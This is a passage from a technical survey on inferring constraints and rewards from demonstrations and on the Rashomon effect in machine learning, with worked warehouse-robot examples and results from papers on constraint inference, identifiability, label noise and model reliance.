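To avoid forbidding everything, Scobee and Sastry build the constraint from small bans, each on a single state, action or feature (a property of a step, such as a wet floor). Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no bans.
2. For each possible ban, calculate the share of trajectories that would break it at least once under the current model.
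3. Discard every ban that a demonstration breaks, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much this ban would improve the match between the predicted trajectories and the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop. Otherwise add the ban and return to step 2.

After i rounds, the chosen bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best possible set of i bans would remove. This fraction is 75% for two bans and never falls below 63%. The guarantee covers only how much probability the bans remove, and a false ban can remove a lot.

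Step 4 measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the three-route example, the divergence starts at 1.35. Banning the first route lowers it to 0.13, and then banning the third lowers it to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry use for their main results, the algorithm would ban both routes.

The divergence depends on the proportions of the demonstrated trajectories, not their number, so the algorithm would ban the third route after a single trip. If the robot really avoids only the first route, the chance of this false ban is 88% after one trip, 28% after ten and 0.2% after fifty.

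Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both produced more false bans. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely even though many of the inferred bans were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found constraints of all three types. It missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right of the start and demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed.

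The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and inferred the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. The algorithm located the obstacle but wrongly banned three cells. It did not ban some of the obstacle's cells because its earlier bans had made visits to them unlikely.

The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so a single lapse caused by a faulty sensor would rule out the intended constraint, as it would with a tolerance of zero. Liu and colleagues distinguish *hard* constraints, which allow no violations, from *soft* ones, which only keep the average cost of violations below a limit, so a recorded lapse does not necessarily rule out a soft constraint.

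### Keeping every constraint that fits

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the same clue but don't immediately choose a single constraint. They assume that the demonstrator takes the trajectory with the lowest objective value the constraint allows, or comes within a known factor of that value. Any physically possible trajectory with a lower value must then break the constraint.

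In the three-route example, this reasoning shows that the first route is forbidden and the second is allowed. It leaves the third undecided, which seems fairer than treating it as forbidden, because a robot in a hurry had no reason to take it. But the reasoning weakens quickly when demonstrators are imprecise. If the robot's three-minute route may take up to 50% longer than the best allowed one, only routes under 3/1.5 = 2 minutes must be forbidden. The first route takes exactly two minutes, so the reasoning no longer shows that it is forbidden.

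Chou and colleagues tried the method on a 5-by-5 grid, where the forbidden area could be any of 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) sets of cells. They counted how many sets remained possible after each demonstration.

| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited cells are safe | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also, cheaper routes are unsafe | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The first row has 256 sets because no demonstration visited eight of the cells, and each of those cells could be either allowed or forbidden. This method can never prove an unvisited cell safe, so it always remains possible that all eight are forbidden. In the last three sets, six of the eight cells are forbidden, along with at least one of the other two. Chou and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell these three sets apart, because no task has a more efficient route that passes through only one of those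 two cells.

An observer can find out what is certain without listing every remaining set. Chou and colleagues' program treats each cell in turn as safe and searches for a forbidden area that still fits the demonstrations. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator moves at most a distance Δx per step, even perfect demonstrations can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge of a forbidden area. A trajectory that goes deeper must first land in this outer layer, and that violation is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided the trajectory. For continuous motion, only the boundary itself can be proved forbidden. What can be inferred also depends on the demonstrator's goal. If the goal is to minimise distance, a demonstration along a straight line reveals no forbidden states, because there is no shorter path to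 rule out.

Bayesian methods also keep the alternatives, but attach a probability to each. Liu and colleagues list several, including variational methods, which approximate these probabilities when there are too many constraints to calculate them exactly. Suppose the observer initially gives each of the three-route robot's two unused routes an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. After ten trips, the probability is 72% that only the first is forbidden and 28% that both are. After fifty, the probability that both are forbidden is 98%.

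In the layout where "wet" and "person" block the same route, the ratio of their probabilities never changes from its starting value. A Bayesian report of 50% each would describe the tie accurately, but the figure would come from the observer's initial assumption, not from the robot's behavior.

### Constraints as neural networks

Checking bans one at a time becomes impractical when positions and movements are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of bans with a neural network that estimates whether each combination of state and action is allowed. In the paper's example, the shorter of two bridges has a lion on it. An agent trained only to arrive quickly takes the short bridge, while the demonstrator takes the long one.

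Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current constraints. Training then adjusts the network to rate the agent's trajectories as less acceptable and the demonstrator's as more acceptable. A further penalty on forbidding behaviour pushes the network to forbid only what is needed to explain the demonstrations.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on Ant, a simulated walking robot that must not go more than three units behind its starting point. Their method and an imitation-learning method both matched the expert demonstrator. They then applied the learned constraints to a different robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, where only their method still reached the expert's level. The imitation-learning method and a simpler classifier avoided all violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint,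 which suggests that their learned constraints ruled out far too much.

So two constraints that worked equally well for the original robot had very different results when another robot had to follow them. The successful transfer depended partly on a decision by Anwar and colleagues, who retrained the networks for the second robot using only the Ant's position because the two robots had little else in common. This excluded any rival constraint on the Ant's joints or speed before learning began.

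### Rules about order and time

Many constraints concern the order of events rather than places to avoid. *Linear temporal logic* adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a formula can require a robot to fetch a mug before it goes to the coffee machine.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) builds formulas from three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be complete, and orders between subtasks. The program returns a probability distribution over formulas. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, because demonstrations are unlikely to satisfy a demanding formula by accident. When the researchers instead gave all satisfied formulas the same likelihood, simple and uninformative ones tended to get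 the highest probability.

Preferring demanding formulas can produce a rule stricter than the real one, as a table-setting experiment shows. Six people gave 71 demonstrations with eight items of tableware. The real rule was to keep hands away from the centrepiece, place the items required for the meal, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Under one set of starting probabilities, the correct formula was always among the top five. Under another, the top formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

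That order was only a habit, and four of the 71 demonstrations broke it. Shah and colleagues describe a penalty under which one violation cancels four demonstrations that fit, so the four violations would cancel only 16 of the other 67. A robot that follows extra ordering constraints still sets the table correctly, so Shah and colleagues consider them harmless. But a monitor using the same formula would reject the four demonstrations that broke the order, even though they were acceptable.

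Shah and colleagues' method ignores the cost of the demonstrator's choices, so it can infer a rule from what is only a habit. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use that cost to test each candidate rule. Their program proposes a short formula that the demonstrations satisfy, then searches for a lower-cost trajectory that also satisfies it. If it finds one whose cost is lower by more than the demonstrator's assumed imprecision would explain, the formula must be missing something, so the program rejects it and proposes another.

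In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a single demonstration, the program returned a formula that required visiting the mug before the coffee machine, but not the coffee machine before the goal. The formula was wrong but consistent with the demonstration. On that floor plan, the best possible trajectory happened to be equally good with or without the missing requirement.

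A second demonstration, on a different floor plan, resolved the ambiguity. The robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, which made its trip longer than necessary unless the order mattered. Given both demonstrations, the program first tried a formula with no order, found a shorter trajectory, and then returned the correct formula. This search and the earlier one ended at the same formula size, so preferring shorter formulas would not have revealed the error.

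A test with a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) gave similar results. After one demonstration, the program confused the building the drone had to avoid with one of the places it had to visit. With two or more demonstrations, it recovered the right formula.

In another test, people used virtual reality to show a robot arm how to prepare a drink. Both demonstrations passed through a region that had nothing to do with the task, and the program left it out of the formula. Chou and colleagues explain that passing through the region added no effort to the trajectory, so the program did not have to include it. If Shah and colleagues' method had measured effort, it might have left out the fork-before-spoon habit for the same reason.

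### Learning without unsafe data

By 2026, researchers had methods for complex robots, but those based on optimal control needed exact equations for how the robot moves. Those based on reinforcement learning needed either live exploration, during which the robot might break the constraint, or stored data from other robots that might have broken it.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove both requirements. They first train a model of the robot's movements on the safe demonstrations alone. They then use the model to simulate small changes to the demonstrated actions over a short period, so no real robot has to carry them out. If a changed version earns more reward than the original, counting an estimate of what the robot could earn afterwards, the method treats it as a violation.

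A second part of the training applies optimality conditions to the demonstrations. The conditions are roughly that no small change to the best allowed trajectory can increase the reward without breaking a constraint.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative with a higher reward than the demonstration must break the constraint in at least one step, if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. The proof also doesn't identify which steps break the constraint, and training raises the network's average "forbidden" score across all the alternative's steps. Some harmless steps may therefore be treated as violations, although Zhang and colleagues report that a substantial share of the steps are violations.

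ICSDICE is an earlier method that also learns from 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe data. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and real forbidden areas averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. For both methods, the test marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden. The result therefore shows that the new method locates the forbidden area more accurately, but not whether it would forbid the right amount without that fixed percentage.

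On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was on a version of Ant, where violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps and the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. The reward rose on two of the robots.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler problem in which the form of the constraint was known and only one number was missing, the position behind which the robot must not go.

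| Robot | True limit | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

For BlockedAnt, both methods are off by about one unit, one by forbidding some safe space and the other by allowing some unsafe space. Zhang and colleagues link their method's error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well.

The method still needs a known reward, and its simulated alternatives are only as accurate as its model of movements the demonstrator never made. It also returns a single network. A simulated shortcut through a wet, occupied aisle would count as a violation, but the training data would not determine whether the network should mark the water, the person, or some mixture of the two as the reason.

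Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, acknowledge that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and don't try to recover the real one. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, instead estimates how promising each action is from its reward and how closely the resulting states resemble those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, it discourages estimates higher than that of the most similar demonstrated step. This may be enough for a robot that only has to behave safely, but it wouldn't tell an auditor which rule the demonstrator was following.

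## Which ambiguity remains however much data there is?

Whether more demonstrations would help an observer decide between "wet" and "person" depends on why both rules fit. Parikh sorts the causes of multiplicity into three groups. *Statistical* causes are small samples and noise. *Structural* causes lie in the problem itself, so several answers would fit equally well even with unlimited data of the same kind. *Procedural* causes are the choices and limits of whoever fits the model.

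| Source | Warehouse example | Effect of more visits to the same situations |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | The robot sometimes breaks its constraint by accident, so a few visits can mislead the observer | The accidents average out |
| Structural | Nobody has seen the robot at a wet, empty aisle or a dry, occupied one | None |
| Procedural | The program that writes the rules breaks ties in favour of "wet" | None, until somebody changes the program |

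Suppose the robot does the opposite of what its constraint requires on one visit in ten, at random. A single visit to a dry aisle with a person in it would favour the wrong rule 10% of the time. Repeated visits remove this statistical ambiguity. After eleven, the majority would favour the wrong rule only about 0.03% of the time.

The actual record has no visits to such aisles, so even a million repeats of the four recorded situations would still leave 16 functions.

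Parikh writes that statistical multiplicity vanishes in the limit of infinite data. This is true if the tolerance shrinks with the sampling error. With a fixed tolerance, more data removes only the models that qualified by chance. If the two COMPAS rule sets have true accuracies of 0.65 and 0.62, a four-point tolerance will admit both even with a billion records.

### From noise to more good models

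Noise means randomness in the outcome itself. Whether somebody reoffends within two years depends partly on events that no dataset could contain. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this randomness helps explain why so many datasets about people have many good models. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and somebody flips 20% of the labels at random, its error rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
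2. Higher variance means a larger gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The main term in their bound on this gap is proportional to the square root of the variance divided by the number of records. In the example it grows by 46%, and the analyst would need about twice as many records to bring it back down.
3. The analyst notices the gap when testing the model on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
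4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so its Rashomon ratio is higher.

For the third step, the researchers added noise to four real datasets and chose a decision tree's depth by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on records left out of its training. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased. For the fourth step, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets. The ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more variables.

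They also prove the fourth step for trees under two conditions. Every leaf of every good tree must get clearly more records right than wrong, and the data must include enough uninformative features that no good tree can use those alone. The number of bad trees then grows much faster than the number of good ones as levels are added.

The fourth step is about the share of good models, which can rise while their number falls. For example, if warehouse rules can only require a feature to be present, the Rashomon ratio rises but the number of perfect functions falls from 16 to 9, even though no demonstration refuted the other seven. Steps 3 and 4 also depend on the analyst's decision to simplify, so part of the path is procedural in Parikh's terms, even though it starts with noise.

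Noise also has a more direct effect, which doesn't depend on any decision by the analyst. A second model that is wrong on 15% of cases before the labels are flipped is wrong on 29% afterwards. Its distance from the first model shrinks from five points to three, so it now falls within a tolerance of four points. Random flips shrink every gap in the same proportion, and more records with the same noise will not widen the gaps again, so with a fixed tolerance, noise can enlarge the Rashomon set however much data there is.

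Semenova and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on 12 datasets using trees of depth four, with up to 25% of the labels flipped and 25 random draws at each noise level. As noise increased, the number of good trees rose on average. The good trees also disagreed with each other more on most datasets, but disagreement stayed about the same on FICO and Bar. The researchers acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and disagreement better than theory does. Their theorem shows that noise raises an upper limit on disagreement, but disagreement itself may not rise.

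*Data as a Lever* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that more overlap between the classes shrinks the Rashomon set, because it uses a different kind of threshold. The paper compares versions of a dataset for the same task, and argues that the standard for a good model should depend on the task and stay fixed however analysts process the data. If a good model must have an error below 28%, both models in the example qualify before the labels are flipped, but only the first qualifies afterwards. So noise can shrink the set when the threshold is fixed, even though it enlarges the set when the threshold is relative to the best available model.

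### Random choices during training

Training a neural network starts from random weights, goes through the examples in a random order, and often uses *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different networks. In a September 2026 study, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella and colleagues separated these three sources of randomness. For each setup, they trained 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, 100 only in data order, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

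On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement within them. Accuracy varied more between these networks, so fewer came close to the best one. Varying the data order or the dropout usually produced more near-best networks, which agreed with each other more. Varying all three together gave results similar to those for starting weights alone. The number of near-best networks is therefore a misleading guide to how much the choice between them affects the predictions.

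The differences between the sources were smaller on the images, but disagreement could still be large. For up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed. This figure overstates how much two typical networks differ. Each is wrong on about 14% of images, so they can disagree on at most 28%, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. The figure for the whole pool is higher because different networks make different mistakes.

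These sets contain only networks produced by one training procedure, so they probably understate the full range. The study also used one kind of network for tables and another for images, so it cannot show whether the kind of network or the kind of data made the difference.

An analyst can remove this variation by fixing the random seeds, the numbers that determine each random choice. The analyst will then get the same network every time, but the other 99 will fit as well as before, so reproducing a network doesn't show that it is the right one.

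Sometimes a unique best answer exists, but the search procedure misses it. Parikh cites work showing that CART, a standard method that picks one question at a time, rarely produces a tree within the Rashomon set of the best small trees. A better search would find the unique answer without new data. It would not help the warehouse observer, because even a perfect search returns all 16 functions.

### When data determine a range

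Economists use the term *partial identification* for cases where even unlimited data determine only a set of possible answers. Parikh describes this set as a Rashomon set at tolerance zero, computed on the whole population instead of a sample. The 16 warehouse functions are an example of such a set.

A set of answers can still be informative. Suppose that next month all eight situations are equally common and the robot makes no mistakes. It will stay out of the wet, occupied aisles (a quarter of visits) and enter the dry, empty ones (another quarter). The record doesn't determine what it will do on the other half, so it will stay out on somewhere between 25% and 75% of visits, and more repeats will not narrow that range.

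Medical data can have the same problem. Suppose half the patients in a group choose to take a drug, and 70% of those who take it recover, compared with 50% of the others. Nobody knows what would have happened to each patient under the other choice, and healthier people may have been more likely to take the drug. Without further assumptions, the drug's average effect on recovery could be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. Parikh credits Manski with showing in 1990 that more observations of this kind cannot narrow such a range.

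Some structural ambiguity doesn't matter. Ten units in one layer of a neural network can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without changing the function the network computes. Ambiguity matters more when two explanations fit everything observed equally well but predict different results if something is changed. For example, if X affects Y and Y affects Z, the three variables can show exactly the same statistical pattern as when Y affects both X and Z. Changing X would alter Z only in the first case.

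### Constraint or goal?

Explanations of behaviour have this problem too. A robot that always takes a three-minute route instead of a two-minute one may be forbidden to take the shorter route, or it may be allowed to take it but have a reward function that penalises crossing wet floors. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) that it is difficult to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or both.

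A constraint and a dislike can lead to almost the same behavior. Consider the three routes from the previous section, with rewards of −2, −3 and −5. If a constraint forbids the first route, the robot takes the second with probability 0.88. If the robot instead dislikes the first route as much as five extra minutes of travel, the probability is 0.87. Very long records could distinguish these two probabilities, but a stronger dislike could make them arbitrarily close. The behavior would differ if the first route saved an hour, because the robot would then take it despite the dislike, but not if a constraint forbade it.

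Even without constraints, behaviour does not determine the reward function, which states numerically what an agent is trying to achieve. The best-known reason is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number η(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + η(s) − γη(s′)

Here a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. When the changes are added up along a trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best trajectory doesn't change.

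Suppose γ = 1 and a wet aisle has a potential of 5, while every other state has a potential of zero. The new reward subtracts 5 when the robot enters the aisle and adds 5 when it leaves. Someone who looked only at the penalty for entering would conclude that the robot dislikes wet floors, although its behaviour is unchanged.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that rewards for states and actions remain ambiguous in this way however rich the data are. The result applies to a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often but never with certainty, as in Scobee and Sastry's model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the extreme example of a reward function equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator chooses each action. This function fits the demonstrator's behaviour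 perfectly but contains no information beyond it.

### What a binding constraint hides

A constraint *binds* when the demonstrator is at its limit and would go further if allowed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a binding constraint makes the reward more ambiguous than potential shaping alone does. They assume the observer knows the constraint and wants to find the reward, which is the reverse of the usual problem in constraint inference.

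The example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. In a warehouse, the actions could be taking a slow aisle or a fast one. Without a constraint, the robot would take the fast aisle e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 88% of the time. A constraint limits this to 75%, so the robot takes the fast aisle exactly 75% of the time.

With a single state, shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards, so the difference between them should be identifiable. The table shows what the robot would do for several values of this difference.

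| Reward difference | Use of the fast aisle without a limit | With a limit of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

Any difference of about 1.1 or more produces the same behaviour under the limit. An observer who sees 75% can tell that the robot's preference for the fast aisle is at least about 1.1, but not how much larger it is.

The theorem describes every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. When the relevant functions are smooth, it amounts to

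r = g + u + c − e

The observer can calculate g from the behaviour, and u is any potential shaping. The other two terms, c and e, are the extra ambiguity. The term c adds reward for whatever a binding constraint limits, such as using the fast aisle. It can be arbitrarily large but never negative, because too low a reward would bring the robot below the limit. The term e lowers the reward of actions that the demonstrator never takes. The behaviour doesn't show whether the demonstrator finds such an action slightly worse than the alternatives or a thousand times worse. This term disappears if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally, as Scobee and Sastry's model assumes.

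When a constraint of this kind does not bind, it hides none of the goal, but it also has no effect on the observed behavior. The observer can therefore detect it only when it binds, and it then hides part of the goal.

If neither the reward nor the limit is known, even more explanations fit the data. The reward difference could be 1.1 with no limit, or with any limit of 75% or higher. It could also be anything above 1.1 with a limit of exactly 75%. No amount of data from the same robot doing the same task would tell these cases apart.

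One response is to treat the constraint as part of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for demonstrators of this type, some penalty always reproduces the constrained behaviour exactly. In the example, that penalty is about 0.9, which reduces the reward difference from 2 to 1.1. The same penalty no longer reproduces the behaviour when the task changes. If urgent orders raise the difference to 4, the robot with the constraint still uses the fast aisle 75% of the time, while the robot with the penalty uses it 96% of the time.

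They also ask when a learned reward stays correct under small changes to how actions lead to new states and any change to the constraint's limits. Under their assumptions, this requires knowing the demonstrator's reward exactly, apart from a constant added everywhere, so shaping is no longer harmless. Suppose the learned reward subtracts 5 for turning left, because that used to lead into the wet aisle, and adds 5 for driving out of that aisle. If somebody rearranges the shelves so that a left turn leads elsewhere, the robot still loses 5 for turning left but never gets it back.

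### How researchers get a unique answer

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that researchers commonly respond to this ambiguity by adding assumptions until the data determine one reward. Constraint inference already assumes the reward is known, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the problem that way. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains that algorithms generally also look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations.

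An observer who is wrong about the reward can infer a constraint that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Suppose the observer sees the robot use the fast aisle 75% of the time. If the observer believes the reward difference is 2, the robot seems to use the aisle too rarely, and the observer concludes that something limits its use. If the true difference is 1.1, there is no limit, and the observer has mistaken a mild preference for a rule. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An observer who believes the difference is 1.1 when it is really 2 will think the reward fully explains the robot's behavior and miss the limit.

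The usual tests are unlikely to reveal either mistake. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so they add their own constraints to simulated environments and train artificial experts to obey them, which lets them check the answers. The assumed reward is then also correct by design, so a good score is little evidence of what would happen with a wrong one.

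Preferring the smallest constraint can also lead to the wrong rule. Of the four warehouse candidates that ignore the shift, "wet and person" forbids the fewest situations, so an observer with this preference would choose it even if the real constraint was to keep away from people. The preference does protect against inventing constraints, a real danger when likelihood alone favours forbidding everything. But it permits situations when the evidence is unclear, and nothing in the demonstrations shows that this is better than forbidding them.

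### Demonstrators with different goals

Another approach is to observe several demonstrators who have different goals but follow the same constraints, such as drivers heading for different places under the same speed limit. If the goals are known, comparing the demonstrators can distinguish a constraint from a penalty. Suppose one robot has a reward difference of 2 and another has a difference of 4, and both use the fast aisle exactly 75% of the time. A limit of 75% explains both robots' behavior. A penalty would have to be 0.9 for the first and 2.9 for the second, so no single penalty explains both.

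Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove a general version of this for demonstrators who act optimally. Even if their rewards are known, no single penalty may explain all the demonstrators' behaviour. The paper also shows that a reward alone can fail to keep an agent safe. If a robot's best choice is to divide its time between two aisles, and it has no built-in tendency to vary its behaviour, any reward that explains this must make the two aisles equally rewarding. The robot could then do just as well by always using the fast aisle, which would break the limit.

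Their own method doesn't need the rewards as input. It assumes that every demonstrator is safe and that the constraints limit average quantities, such as minutes per trip spent on wet floors. Any mixture of safe behaviours is then also safe. If one robot averages ten minutes on wet floors and none near people, and another averages the reverse, a robot that averages five minutes of each must also respect the constraints.

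Lindner and colleagues prove that nothing outside these mixtures can be certified as safe without further assumptions. For any other behaviour, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the demonstrations optimal and that behaviour unsafe. A robot that avoids both wet floors and people is not a mixture of the two demonstrators, so the method cannot certify it, although most people would consider it the safest of the three. More demonstrators enlarge the certified set only if they behave differently enough. If the demonstrators act optimally, and their rewards are linear and come from the same distribution as those of future tasks, the method eventually earns as much reward as it would if the real constraints were known. Even then, it may have found enough safe behaviour for tasks of that kind without finding the constraints themselves.

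*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks keeps an agent safe on a new task.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to recover both the shared constraints and the individual preferences. Their algorithm, MOCI, receives a mixture of trajectories without labels showing who produced them. It repeats three steps:

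1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of demonstrator.
2. Adjust each type's preferences to fit its trajectories.
3. Forbid the unvisited states that most increase the likelihood of all the trajectories together, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

In the main test, ten trajectories came from a demonstrator that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI correctly marked water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless cells that neither demonstrator had visited.

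On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. If each cell is either right or wrong, these errors amount to less than one wrong cell out of 25 for MOCI and about six and nine for the earlier methods. Separating the demonstrators' preferences seems to have contributed little to this accuracy. When the researchers made MOCI treat all the trajectories as coming from a single type, the average error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types. The difference is less than a tenth of a cell and well within the variation between runs. Two types explained the trajectories slightly better, so the observer learns more from the separation about what the demonstrators wanted than about what they were forbidden to do.

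The test also does not settle whether the demonstrators avoided water because of a constraint or a goal. Both demonstrators had a negative preference for water as well as a ban on it, and one with a strong enough dislike and no ban would have produced nearly the same trajectories. MOCI reports both a dislike and a ban, but it only considers banning cells that nobody visited, and the demonstrations cannot show whether the dislike or the ban kept the demonstrators out of those cells.

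## Do models that behave alike have the same explanation?

When two candidates give the same answers on every demonstration, an observer can still examine how each reaches its answers. The most common kind of explanation measures how much a model depends on each input. "Wet" and "person" agree on every warehouse demonstration, but "wet" depends only on the floor and "person" depends only on people.

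### How much does a model rely on an input?

*Model reliance* is how much a model's loss grows when analysts make one input uninformative, usually by shuffling its values among the records. Shuffling keeps each value as common as before but removes the input's connection to the correct answer. Analysts report either the ratio of the new loss to the old one or the difference between them. A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0, means that the model does just as well without the input.

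Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended this idea to the whole Rashomon set. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among the models in the set. If the lowest reliance is well above zero, every good model needs the input. If it is zero, at least one good model can do without it.

In the warehouse, shuffling the values of "wet floor" among the four demonstrations gives each one the wrong value half the time. The table shows how much this raises the error rate for the four simplest candidates and for one that depends on the shift.

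| Stay out if | Reliance on wet floor | Reliance on person | Reliance on night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| person | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| wet and person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| wet or person | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| wet and person, or wet at night | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

Across all 16 perfect functions, reliance on the floor ranges from 0 to 0.5, and so does reliance on people. The two figures add up to 0.5 for every function, so none can ignore both inputs. The ranges alone don't show this connection.

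The last column is misleading for the last rule, which does depend on the shift, but only in wet, empty aisles. Shuffling the shift never produces such an aisle, so the measure misses this dependence. It can distinguish "wet" from "person" only because shuffling the floor does produce wet, empty aisles. The differences in reliance therefore come from the rules' answers in situations nobody recorded.

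Ciaperoni and colleagues measured model class reliance for 2,003 COMPAS rule sets, the complete Rashomon set for their settings. To make an input uninformative, they swapped the first half of its values with the second half, then divided the new score by the old one. The score includes a penalty for length, which makes reliance look smaller. If the swap raises a two-rule set's error from 0.35 to 0.45, the ratio of the errors is 1.29. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per rule, the scores are 0.55 and 0.65, and the ratio falls to 1.18. The result also depends on the order of the records. If a warehouse log alternated between dry and wet aisles, swapping its halves would change nothing, and even the rule "wet" would seem not to rely on the floor.

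The researchers then estimated the same ranges from random samples of 400 rule sets. Averaged over 48 samples, the estimates were consistently close to the true values. A sample of 400 has only about a one in five chance of including any particular rule set, so most samples would miss a single rule set with unusually low reliance. The close match suggests that many of the 2,003 rule sets lie near the extremes. Sampling therefore seems good enough to estimate the range.

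### Credit models with different priorities

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model on a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO. The models use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether the person will default on a loan. For four of the seven, the paper also measures reliance on three inputs, as a ratio of losses.

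| Model | Accuracy | AUC | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 0.799 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.806 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the values for share of available credit in use among borrowers raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% but leaves the additive model's loss unchanged. Someone who fitted only one of these models would probably draw the wrong conclusion about what good credit models need.

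However, the seven models do not perform equally well. AUC ranges from 0.757 to 0.806 and accuracy from 0.697 to 0.738, and a random forest scores lowest on both. A tolerance of one to three points of accuracy would exclude it. The four models in the table are within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, and each one's accuracy varies by about two points between test samples. Their different priorities are therefore unlikely to result from some models being much worse than others.

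The additive model may still use all three inputs despite its low reliance on each, because a model that spreads its weight over several overlapping inputs loses little when one of them becomes useless. The comparison also includes only one fitting method of each kind, so it shows that good models can differ but not how much.

### How stable is the range?

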